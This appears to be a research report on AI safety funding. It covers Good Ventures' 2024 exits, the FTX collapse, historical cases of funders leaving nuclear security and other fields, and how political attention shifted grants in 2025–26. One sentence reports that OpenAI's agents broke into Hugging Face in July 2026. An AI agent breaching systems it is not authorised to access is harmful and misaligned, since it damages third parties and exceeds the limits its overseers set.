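Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was among the groups that said publicly what the exits had cost them. Good Ventures had supported much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026, but other projects on these subjects had no secure funding. A Rethink Priorities staff member tentatively estimated that the exits had also cost it significant funding for research on digital minds. It had replaced part of that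 funding, but without any long-term commitments.

Lightcone's losses had begun earlier. Habryka recalled that about 14 months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy had refused to pay for anything except LessWrong, after six months of delays and before discussing how much he needed. As a result, he largely stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a scheme meant to help donors other than Jaan Tallinn support important projects. Lightspeed had needed Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant funder, to cover its running costs.

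After June 2024, Habryka understood that Lightcone could no longer get any money from Good Ventures. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka from finding more funders, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone, which replaced some of its lost income. This suggests that an organisation with another established supporter can survive a complete exit by Good Ventures.

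Some of the possible damage is harder to document. Habryka worried that people would avoid following an argument to an unpopular conclusion if they might lose their funding for it. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's word that staff and others had become more cautious. He said he hadn't wanted this and promised to try to reduce it.

### A partial reversal

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again. It would also consider the wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, judging those grants case by case. The announcement didn't mention rationalist projects, wild animals or invertebrates.

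Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a huge change, because it was already finding other donors for work that Good Ventures wouldn't support. But the gap still mattered for a small field. Digital minds researchers hadn't been able to rely on their largest potential donor for more than 15 months, and any who had moved to other work wouldn't return just because funding was possible again. Open Philanthropy still hadn't decided which of its teams would handle the subject or whether to invite applications.

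Moskovitz's relations with Habryka have apparently improved as well. He is backing Habryka's Lightcone Commons, whose rule against vetoing other donors' grants is close to what both men said they wanted in 2024.

### How the two shocks compare

FTX's grantees had almost no usable warning. The Centre for Effective Altruism had listed the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its filings, but that was a general precaution. Some people had more specific doubts in private. After the collapse, Habryka wrote that he had told many colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty, and that most of the senior people he had asked shared his distrust. None of them had expected fraud on this scale. He added that his sources wanted confidentiality because they feared retaliation. A grantee outside these circles would have heard little of this.

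Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it told the public, and it could still pay what it had promised. But the announcement included no timetable for the exits. One person compared the situation to a mass layoff, for which US law requires more notice than for a single dismissal because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. Grantees who lose the same funder at the same time likewise compete for the same few replacement donors, so a funder that leaves a whole subject arguably owes its grantees more notice than one that drops a single project.

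The immediate losses to AI safety may have been similar in size. Perhaps $11–14 million of FTX promises went unpaid, and the Good Ventures exits affected less than about $17 million of work a year. But the effects on the field's total funding were very different. FTX's collapse also ended any hope that its giving would grow to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Coefficient Giving's AI commitments still more than doubled the year after the Good Ventures exits.

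Any donor interested in AI safety with money to spare could have rescued a project that FTX had funded, but a project that Good Ventures had ruled out needed a donor who disagreed with Good Ventures about the subject or minded the controversy less. Open Philanthropy tried to find such donors. It hired its first director of partnerships in December 2024, and by the following March, according to Berger, it had recommended grants worth tens of millions of dollars to dozens of other donors. Those grants covered nearly all its causes, so they don't show how many of the abandoned projects found a new supporter. Habryka doubted that new donors could be truly independent if they worked through an organisation so closely tied to Moskovitz. Moskovitz replied that he would be happy to leave its board if other donors took a larger role.

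Having more funders would also cause problems. One person in the 2024 discussion pointed out that FTX had rushed money into projects that looked bad, some of which were bad, and that this damaged the reputation of everyone associated with them. Other donors might be less careful than Good Ventures about work that could cause trouble for AI safety as a whole. He wanted both a variety of funders and caution, but doubted that the field could have both.

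FTX's collapse may also have contributed to the Good Ventures decision. Moskovitz said that when FTX arrived, he felt the field was finally gaining more large donors, and that he became fixated on their absence after it collapsed. He had also found that a second big foundation didn't protect him from criticism, because outsiders assumed he shared Bankman-Fried's worldview. After November 2022 he was again by far the largest donor, and people connected him with a scandal he hadn't caused, which would help explain why he wanted less to answer for.

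AI safety lost a major donor when FTX collapsed, in the same month that ChatGPT came out. Politicians soon began paying far more attention to AI. A chart of funding and political attention could easily suggest that political interest drives philanthropic money away, even though FTX's collapse had nothing to do with that interest.

Politics mattered to Good Ventures in 2024, mainly because of the possible consequences for the donors. Moskovitz gave fear of retribution for the couple's work in national politics as an example of a strain worth bearing because he believed in the work, but it left him with less energy for causes he was unsure about. The limits on right-of-centre policy work were more directly political, since they affected which side of US politics could get money for AI policy. Neither effect required officials to have lost interest in AI. The veto of California's AI safety bill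 came more than three months after the announcement, so it can't have caused the exits, and Moskovitz said at the time that AI safety deserved more of his attention.

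## How political attention changes what funders support

Politics can change a funder's grants in at least four ways. It can alter the odds that policy work succeeds, make some grants risky for the donor, remove government funding that the donor was supplementing, or produce an emergency that seems more urgent. Only some of these reduce total funding, and one can push money towards long-term research. Nuclear security is a good test case because its largest funder left the field in the early 2020s and published much of its reasoning. Public interest in nuclear weapons had already been low for decades, so an unreceptive US government probably had more to do with the decision.

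### Why attention comes and goes

Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that Americans rarely pay close attention to any one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and remains unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and a few campaigners worry about a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and their interest declines. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the laws and agencies created when interest was high often survive.

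*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern about various issues with reorganisations of the US government. The government reorganised most when public concern peaked or just afterwards, so governments seem to act soon after the public becomes alarmed, if they act at all. The comparison didn't cover private donors, who can act earlier or later because they don't need voters' permission.

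The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and explained in a 1984 book why attention alone isn't enough to change policy. In his account, a policy window opens when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the politics are favourable at the same time. Windows close quickly, so people who start writing their proposal once a window opens are usually too late.

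The collapse of the Soviet Union created this kind of political opportunity. In 1991 Congress began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, under what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program. Benedict (2004), who directed the MacArthur Foundation's work on international security, credits privately funded policy researchers with developing the idea. She puts the philanthropic investment at about $2 million, compared with nearly $8 billion of government spending that had dismantled more than 6,000 warheads. Her employer was one of the funders, and two senators and a future defence secretary did much of the political work, so the result can't be credited to the grants alone. But the case shows why a donor might fund proposals that no official wants yet.

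### Four routes from politics to grants

Politics most directly affects what funders support by changing how likely policy work is to succeed. That likelihood falls when officials stop listening, as it did for the draft AI safety law in the earlier funding-bar example. This effect depends on whether officials are receptive, not on how much attention they pay.

Politics can also make a grant risky for the donor. Donors may fear an investigation, a hostile new law or damage to their reputation, which has concerned Good Ventures. In 1967 a Ford Foundation grant helped fund voter registration in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland, shortly before the city elected its first Black mayor. Critics in Congress cited the grant in 1969, when Congress imposed much stricter rules on private foundations. A donor who worries about these risks can give the same total but choose safer recipients. The worry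 tends to grow as an issue gets more political attention, because more potential critics have heard of it.

Government co-funding is a third way politics can change what funders support. Coefficient Giving paid $5 million towards the National Science Foundation's $20 million AI safety programme, and the government paid the rest. If a government withdrew from a programme like this, the donor's $5 million would fund only a quarter as much research. The donor might then withdraw too, or give more because the work had become neglected.

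A war, an epidemic or a sudden crisis at home can compete with AI safety work for funding. A foundation with a fixed budget has to cut something to respond. One with a large endowment can spend more for a few years, but its board still has limited time to discuss the causes it already supports.

Each of these routes should produce a different pattern of funding cuts. If a funder is responding to falling odds of success, it should cut advocacy before research. If it fears for its reputation, it should drop controversial grantees even when their prospects are good. The loss of co-funding should affect only joint programmes, while an emergency could take money from every existing cause, including those with no connection to politics.

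### When research overtakes advocacy

Suppose a funder is choosing between an advocacy campaign and a technical research project that cost the same and would do the same amount of good if they succeeded. The campaign has a 10% chance of success if officials are receptive and a 1% chance if they aren't. The research has a 3% chance either way.

| Chance that officials are receptive | Advocacy's chance of success | Research's chance of success |
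|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 5.5% | 3% |
| 22% | (0.22 × 10%) + (0.78 × 1%) = about 3% | 3% |
| 10% | (0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 1.9% | 3% |

If there is a 50% chance that officials are receptive, advocacy is nearly twice as good a bet as research. Below about 22%, research becomes the better bet, so at 10% a funder who follows these numbers will pay for research. Total funding stays the same, but more of it goes to long-term work, because technical research usually takes longer to produce results than a campaign for a bill. Bad political news can therefore have the opposite effect to the one we would expect if the claim under test were true.

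Whether to fund advocacy or technical research depends heavily on the assumptions. If the law would do twice as much good as the research, a 1.9% chance of passing it is worth as much as a 3.8% chance of the research succeeding, and advocacy is still the better choice. Technical research may also lose value in a hostile political climate, since companies might adopt some expensive safety methods only if the law required them.

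How long a group can wait for receptive officials also matters. Suppose the same money could keep a small policy group going for five years, and each year has an independent 10% chance of bringing receptive officials. The chance of at least one good year is then about 41%. If the group has a 10% chance of success when such a year comes and 1% if none does, its overall chance is about 4.7%, which is higher than the chance for the research. This is Kingdon's argument for having proposals ready. When politics looks bad, it favours funding small, lasting groups rather than large campaigns.

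A funder who cares about neglectedness could also reasonably stay in a field because others have left. Suppose a field gets $30 million a year, and the value of the next dollar halves whenever total funding doubles. If most funders leave and the total drops to $10 million, the next dollar does three times as much good as before, other things being equal. That is just enough to offset the fall in advocacy's chances from 5.5% to 1.9%. But this assumes the field still works at the smaller size. If its experts have taken other jobs, an extra dollar may achieve less than it did before.

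### Nuclear security after the Cold War

Foundation funding for peace and security work fell after the Cold War while foundations' overall giving rose, according to Mary Lord, a long-time analyst of international grants. Pasic cites her finding in *Foundations in Security*, a review for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, but warns that it is hard to say how far grants for new subjects offset the decline. Foundations had begun to treat environmental damage, forced migration and crime as security problems, so traditional arms control grants could fall while the total for security, defined more broadly, stayed level.

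In 2000 the field lost the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had provided $10–12 million of the roughly $40 million in annual funding, according to Benedict. The Merck Fund moved to other priorities at about the same time. Benedict thought interest in traditional arms control had declined as the Cold War ended.

The terrorist attacks of September 2001 brought the public's attention back to security, but the remaining foundations couldn't increase their grants because share prices had fallen. Funding fell as attention grew, for a reason that had little to do with anyone's view of nuclear weapons.

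New money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit founded by the media owner Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn. Benedict reports that it committed about $50 million a year at first and about $25 million by 2003. But much of this paid for direct work, such as removing highly enriched uranium from research laboratories in the former Yugoslavia, and US policy groups got less than they had expected. Total spending on reducing nuclear dangers may well have risen while policy groups had less funding.

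An opinion piece in The Hill lists seven foundations that stopped funding nuclear work before MacArthur did, including Rockefeller, Ford, W. Alton Jones and Hewlett, and suggests that all of them had lost faith in gradual disarmament. At least two of the departures have simpler explanations. W. Alton Jones was dissolved soon after it left. Hewlett's programme began in 2008 as a temporary effort and made its last grants in 2014, after one extension, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

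### Why the MacArthur Foundation left

The MacArthur Foundation had funded nuclear work since the 1980s. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts its nuclear grants at an average of about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, and all private funding at about $47 million a year, which makes MacArthur's share roughly a third. People in the field have also quoted a share of about 45% and attributed it to the foundation. The shares may differ because the counts include different funding. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives an older estimate of only $30 million a year from major US foundations, and $15 million would be half of that.

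From 2015 the foundation's nuclear programme was one of its four "Big Bets", time-limited efforts to achieve a very large change. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. The plan required a stable system of nuclear treaties by 2025 and a global agreement by 2030. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) counted 228 grants to 88 organisations by June 2020, worth $100.8 million.

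The MacArthur Foundation designed this strategy while Barack Obama was president and countries were agreeing at a series of summits to give up nuclear material. Donald Trump's administration then withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran and from a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles. In 2017 MacArthur put more money into defending the treaty system, but it didn't significantly change its methods or what it expected them to achieve.

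The evaluators found that grantees had contributed to several smaller decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and funding to study whether US submarines could use fuel that is less suitable for weapons. Grantees had also kept unofficial talks between governments going. But the treaty system was considerably weaker than in 2015, and the evaluators saw no clear path from this work to the goals for 2025 and 2030. They blamed this partly on narrowing opportunities to change policy and partly on possible gaps in the strategy.

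MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave and announced the decision in 2021. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, an account by foundation staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, gives the same explanation, that they couldn't see how to reach the programme's ambitious goals in the time available. On this account, politics affected MacArthur's funding through the expected-success route. Officials became less receptive, so policy work looked less likely to succeed, and the foundation left.

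That explanation is incomplete, because MacArthur could have replaced an unrealistic goal with a more modest one. One person in the field complained that the foundation never explained why it gave up nuclear work altogether. The evaluation covered one strategy and did not conclude that nuclear grants in general were a poor use of money.

The timing is also odd if the foundation was reacting only to its chances of success, because the chance that officials would be receptive, a factor in the worked example, had just gone up. The evaluators finished in September 2020 and listed the coming presidential election as a major uncertainty. Joe Biden had won it by the end of the year, and in February 2021 the US and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

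Changes inside the foundation may explain more. MacArthur had a new president, who was reviewing its priorities, and its lead nuclear grantmaker had left for another foundation. The person who complained about the missing explanation thought nobody at MacArthur was left by mid-2020 to argue for the programme, and that the board preferred climate and social justice. MacArthur was also winding down its other Big Bets, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, so nuclear work wasn't singled out.

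A managing director told the same outlet that each Big Bet was temporary and had a midpoint review (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). This doesn't fully explain the date either, because the nuclear programme ended earlier than originally planned, according to a footnote in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

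The emergencies of 2020 probably mattered less than their timing suggests. MacArthur borrowed $125 million that year to pay for extra grants in response to the pandemic and racial inequality, so it didn't have to take the money from existing programmes. The emergencies may still have changed its leaders' priorities. There is little sign that nuclear grants threatened the foundation's reputation, and the loss of government co-funding doesn't seem to have played a part.

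Falling public attention therefore accompanied MacArthur's exit more than it caused it. Americans had lost much of their interest in nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, yet the foundation gave $460 million to nuclear security over three decades before its Big Bet, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. Public interest had been low for too long to explain why the foundation left when it did. It could still have had a slow effect if new board members knew and cared less about the subject than their predecessors. The hostile politics of 2017–2020 are a more likely cause, because they weakened the strategy the foundation was reviewing.

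Rising attention didn't reverse the decision. MacArthur ended its payments on schedule at the end of 2023, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

### Who replaced the money

MacArthur reduced the immediate loss by spending $30 million on a final three-year programme. About $12.8 million of this went to ten established organisations that it considered essential to the field.

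Longview Philanthropy was the main new funder. It expected to give around $10 million a year and hired an experienced nuclear grantmaker from the Carnegie Corporation, another large foundation. Toma subtracted that $10 million from MacArthur's usual $15 million and predicted a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. Her forecast assumed that Longview would give as planned and that every other funder would stay in the field. She was also arguing for more nuclear funding, supported by a grant from another philanthropic fund.

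The total understates the disruption, because MacArthur's money mattered most to groups with few other large funders. According to the MacArthur Foundation, nearly half of the ten established organisations found some replacement money while the final programme was running, but most still doubted that they could carry on as before. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because of limited funding. The foundation had spent $5.5 million of its final programme on bringing new people into the field.

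### Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

COVID-19 brought pandemics, a neglected risk, as much attention as any issue is likely to get. The sums below come from different kinds of funders and aren't meant to be added up.

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $460 million | Launch of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development |
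| 2019 | $374 million | International aid for pandemic preparedness, under 1% of all health aid |
| 2020 | Over $20 billion | Philanthropic giving for COVID-19 worldwide, mostly for relief and response |
| 2021 | $65 billion over seven to ten years | White House preparedness plan, most of which Congress didn't fund |
| 2022 | About $1.5 billion of the $3.5 billion requested | CEPI's fundraising for its next five years |
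| 2023 | $338 million | First grants from the Pandemic Fund, a new fund hosted by the World Bank |

In 2020, private donors gave more than 50 times as much for COVID-19 as international aid had provided for pandemic preparedness in 2019. The 2019 estimate comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, and the 2020 estimate from Candid, which collects data on foundations. Very little of the private money was meant to prevent the next pandemic. People who had lost their income or needed medical care couldn't wait, so emergency relief competed for money even with pandemic prevention.

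Preparedness did gain some funding. CEPI raised $1.5 billion in 2022, three times its launch funding, and the Pandemic Fund hadn't existed before COVID-19. Both still raised far less than health experts wanted. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding for preparedness. Interest seems to have declined much as Downs would predict, with donors becoming reluctant once they saw the cost but the new institutions surviving.

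Coefficient Giving had funded biosecurity for years before COVID-19, and it was still committing large sums to it in 2026, when the pandemic was no longer a leading political issue. A donor who looks for neglected problems can fund them even when political attention is low. Most donors can't be expected to do this, since few of those who gave in 2020 had funded preparedness before.

### How foundations can redirect a movement

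A funder that disagrees with a movement's methods, or thinks they are politically hopeless, can keep funding the movement but pay for different work. The best-known research on this concerns the US civil rights movement.

In a 1986 article, the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared foundation grants with the growth and decline of Black protest from the 1950s to 1980. They found that most of the money came after protest had grown, and that foundations didn't start the movement. The grants went largely to moderate organisations with professional staff, such as the legal defence fund founded by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). They called this *channelling*. In their view, it drew the movement towards lawsuits and administration and may have weakened local organising, but it also helped turn the movement's victories into enforceable rights.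 They didn't think it was the main reason that protest declined.

The timing of the grants can't show what the funders intended. Foundations may have wanted to calm the movement, or they may have sympathised with it and chosen the groups that seemed best able to manage a grant. Some of those groups would have become more professional even without the money. The study measured protest using newspaper reports, which miss much local activity, so it may overstate how quickly the grassroots movement faded.

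The Voter Education Project shows how hard channelling can be, because its funders changed the type of activity without making it moderate. Foundations began funding the project in 1962, encouraged by the Kennedy administration, which hoped that registering voters would cause less trouble than sit-ins and Freedom Rides. Some young activists suspected a trick and nearly split their organisation over it. In Mississippi, though, trying to register Black voters provoked as much violence as protest had, and activists used the work to build local movements.

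In a 2019 article, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation set up in 1922, used its money to shift the NAACP's focus from lynching and mob violence to education. She calls this *movement capture*, in which a funder uses its financial power to change the priorities of an organisation that needs its money. In 1930 the fund approved $100,000 for a legal campaign against discrimination, though it paid out much less because the Depression had reduced its assets. The campaign eventually contributed to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation.

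The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputed Francis's account in a published exchange with her. He thinks the NAACP's leaders had more control than she allows. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the association for most of the 1920s, sat on the Garland Fund's board, and several of the fund's white directors cared more about organising workers than about lawsuits. In Witt's view, the NAACP persuaded a doubtful funder to support a strategy the association wanted anyway.

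Politics may also have influenced the NAACP's priorities. Southern senators had blocked a federal anti-lynching bill in 1922, and the NAACP could have concluded for itself that it had a better chance in the courts than in Congress. It hadn't abandoned the issue, since it campaigned for another anti-lynching bill in the 1930s. Francis's evidence makes it plausible that the fund influenced the NAACP's priorities, but nobody can say how much they would have changed without its money.

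Both disputes matter for AI safety because the organisations involved gained money while their mix of work changed, and a chart of total funding would have shown only the growth. The disputes also suggest that evidence of what an organisation planned to do before it spoke to its funder would help to settle similar questions today.

### Money and research attention in AI safety

A dataset compiled in 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers and the founding of organisations. It also measures research attention to 23 subjects by counting the papers on each. The compiler concludes that money and research attention rarely rise together, and that one often follows the other by years.

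Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is the most extreme case of research growing with little dedicated funding. Papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset contains only about $1 million of grants specifically for the subject. That is about 37 times as many papers per dollar as the field's average. Funding for evaluations, which test what models can do, also came late. An early evaluation group started in 2022, but the dataset has no itemised grants for such work before 2024. From 2024 on, it lists about $97 million, mostly from government bodies in Canada, Australia, the US and Europe.

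Some of these gaps come from how the compiler classified the money. AI companies pay for a lot of interpretability research through salaries, which don't appear as grants, and a general grant to a research group may support interpretability without mentioning it. The dataset also counts Redwood Research's grants from 2021 onward as funding for AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are working against their users. Redwood had a formal research agenda on control only by 2023, so the funding seems to arrive about two years early.

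The record of grants is also far from complete. It contains 79 itemised grants worth $764 million, some of which are government budgets that hadn't been spent. Coefficient Giving's itemised grants total $177 million across all years, barely more than the $168 million it committed to AI in 2024 alone. The number of events is a poor measure of activity too, because the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than earlier ones. The paper counts rely on keywords, which miss early work that used different terms and include some papers unrelated to safety.

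The dataset doesn't measure political attention, but its figures for AI governance can be compared with the rise in attention after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Recorded governance grants came to only $0.4 million in 2018. By 2021 they had reached $3.6 million, and they nearly tripled the next year, to $10.3 million, before rising to $18.4 million in 2023. More than half of the increase since 2018 had happened by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had been public for only a month, though the dataset's compiler describes the growth as an explosion after ChatGPT. If the incomplete record is roughly right, philanthropists were already moving into AI policy before most politicians took an interest, and political attention can at most have sped them up.

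## What funders did as politics changed in 2025 and 2026

The US government turned away from AI safety in 2025, but the field's largest funder more than doubled its giving that year. Technical research gained the most. Politics had a clearer effect on funding for policy work, where some funders lost faith in lobbying and others looked for groups that Republicans would listen to. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that wanted Congress to pass strict safety laws, ran out of money.

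### Washington loses interest in safety

Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 President Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The following month, the press reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was about to dismiss roughly 500 recently hired staff. Some worked at the US AI Safety Institute, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) quotes Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, calling such cuts a mistake. He thought the government needed its non-partisan technical experts even if the president wanted a different policy.

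In 2025, the UK and the US both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The UK's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

Officials still paid attention to AI, but they wanted the US to stay ahead of its rivals, which made them less receptive to safety laws. This made policy grants less likely to succeed, but it didn't make AI safety less visible or less controversial.

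Interest in safety revived in mid-2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Totals rose while officials were unreceptive

Coefficient Giving's AI commitments and Longview's giving both more than doubled in 2025, so neither funder acted as if an unsympathetic government had made AI safety a worse cause.

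Renewed political interest can't explain most of the increase planned for 2026 either. That spring, months before the attack on Hugging Face, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving was already forecasting about $1 billion in AI grants. The organisation committed $352 million in August, after the attack, but its staff had spent the spring speeding up grantmaking. If it approved the $160 million grant to Resolution that month, that grant alone made up nearly half of the total.

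Coefficient Giving says its urgency comes from AI progress and the new donors it expects. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants now thinks transformative AI may come sooner, largely because AI systems have improved quickly, especially at writing software, and AI companies' revenue has grown fast. The organisation doesn't list politics among its reasons, though a funder might prefer not to mention politics even if it mattered.

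### Technical research took a larger share

Coefficient Giving now publishes only selected grants, so outsiders can't sort all its AI grants by type. They can still use its totals to estimate roughly how the funding was split in two of the years.

| Type of work | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million (27%) | $157 million (45%) |
| Everything else in the AI total | $122 million (73%) | $194 million (55%) |
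| AI total | $168 million | $351 million |

Technical research accounted for about three-fifths of the growth. If such research counts as long-term work, this is the opposite of what the claim being tested predicts.

The second row covers security and training, and perhaps some policy work. The policy team directed more than $140 million in 2025. That would be about 40% of the AI total if the total already includes all of that money, or about 29% of the two combined if it includes none. There is no matching policy figure for 2024, so policy's share could have risen or fallen.

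For 2026, the only evidence is four large grants, to Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Most of that money is for technical research, but the organisation chose which grants to give as examples, and together they make up less than a third of the expected total. The categories are also blurred, since Muehlhauser, who works on policy, was one of two people who recommended the grant to Epoch AI, which mainly collects data.

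Technical grants had been low partly because of the hiring problems Berger described in his review of 2024, which were unrelated to politics. Favaloro, who works on these grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote in a forum comment that he had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Some of the growth in 2025 was therefore probably the organisation catching up.

Technical research isn't always long-term, either. In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. A funder who takes that possibility seriously will prefer safety methods that companies can use soon over theories that need a decade of work. Funders could therefore move money away from slow research even if politics hadn't changed.

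### Security and journalism

Coefficient Giving often writes "AI safety and security" where it might once have written only "AI safety". In October 2025 it described its support for the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security as a response to national security risks. The think tanks study controls built into AI chips and ways to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

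Officials who worry about China may find this more appealing than talk of AI escaping human control. But the organisation listed the grants among its achievements of the past ten years, so some of the work probably began before the political change. The new label is therefore weak evidence that the organisation has changed what it funds.

Public communication has gained some money. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for newsrooms and other reporting projects. The announcement came in October 2026, when AI safety was back in the news, though the centre may have planned it earlier. Over about 15 months, that is roughly $8 million a year, which is a lot for specialist journalism but well under 1% of the AI safety funding expected for 2026.

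In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said that AI progress had increased the "political appetite" for advocacy and communications and that many promising projects had appeared. This suggests that funders had not given up on politics by then.

### Looking for conservatives

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was looking for right-of-centre groups to fund before Trump returned to office. Muehlhauser discussed its grants in a November 2024 post in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). When readers pressed him about conservatives, he confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this had little practical effect because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, and his team had found only a few good proposals despite years of searching.

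Habryka disagreed. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and thought its reluctance would discourage people from starting groups that worked with the right. Muehlhauser replied that the figure was wrong, particularly for his own team, and Habryka accepted that it might be much lower for policy work. He still thought Muehlhauser hadn't met most of the people who could do the work.

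Both could be right about the shortage of proposals. If conservatives expect a refusal, they won't apply, so even a grantmaker who is happy to fund them will see very few applications from them.

Muehlhauser also pointed out that many of Good Ventures' grantees already worked with Republicans, and he expected them to do more of it once the party controlled Congress and the White House. Groups can therefore respond to an election without any change in their grants, and a list of recipients would not show that response.

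Good Ventures became more open to right-of-centre AI policy work in October 2025. The day after this was announced, Open Philanthropy still told potential donors that some conservative groups might not suit Good Ventures. The change came nearly a year after the election, so it could be a slow response to the new politics. It could also be part of the foundation's broader return to subjects it had left in 2024, including digital minds, which has little to do with who is president.

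### Why it matters whose money a policy group takes

Coefficient Giving argues that the source of funding matters more in policy work than in charity such as distributing mosquito nets, because officials judge a policy group partly by its funders.

Suppose one donor is known for supporting Democrats and another for supporting Republicans. Each gives $1 million to one of two policy groups, one on the left and one on the right. If each donor funds the group on their own side, each group gets 40 useful meetings with lawmakers' staff. If they swap, the staff become suspicious and each group gets only 20, even though its budget is the same.

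This is one reason why Coefficient Giving usually advises policy donors separately instead of pooling their money. It says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant. It has published no calculation to support this claim, and it has an obvious reason to make it, since it is trying to attract donors. But the basic argument is plausible. It implies that an election can change which donor's money is most useful, and that a conservative donor became more valuable to the field in 2025 even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

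Separate donors help less if outsiders assume that they are working together. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how a Biden adviser and staff hired by that adviser had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Some people called this a conflict of interest. A reporter who follows money this closely could also find that two apparently unrelated donors take advice from the same organisation.

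### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Politicians had just become alarmed about AI, and *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* announced that the group wanted to use this "policy window" to pass a law. It said that many organisations were developing ideas and influence for later.

CAIP drafted a bill that would require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system's release if it wasn't satisfied with the audit. In April 2025 the group revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, giving private auditors a bigger role and reducing bureaucracy. CAIP could lobby openly for the bill because it was a 501(c)(4) organisation. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years.

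In May 2025 CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that it would otherwise have to close. CAIP had ten staff, costs of about $133,000 a month and roughly $150,000 in the bank. The shortage surprised him. Several donors had written six-figure cheques in 2024 after a half-hour call, but CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025 (Green-Lowe, 2025). Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned him down.

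According to Green-Lowe, none of the funders gave a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They told him that other projects looked better, that third parties had advised against CAIP, or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. The last answer is the most direct evidence that political change cost an AI safety group money, but he didn't say who gave it or how many funders agreed.

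The other money he hoped for would have come too late. He didn't expect a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund before September. A private donor had promised to support a charity that CAIP was setting up, but the IRS hadn't yet approved the charity. Some individual donors gave money, but CAIP still closed.

*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an account by a former employee, attributes the closure partly to CAIP's own mistakes. CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. After talking to people who knew the funders, the former employee came to think that CAIP's mistakes had mattered more than it first seemed. Other advocacy groups had no obvious trouble raising money, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

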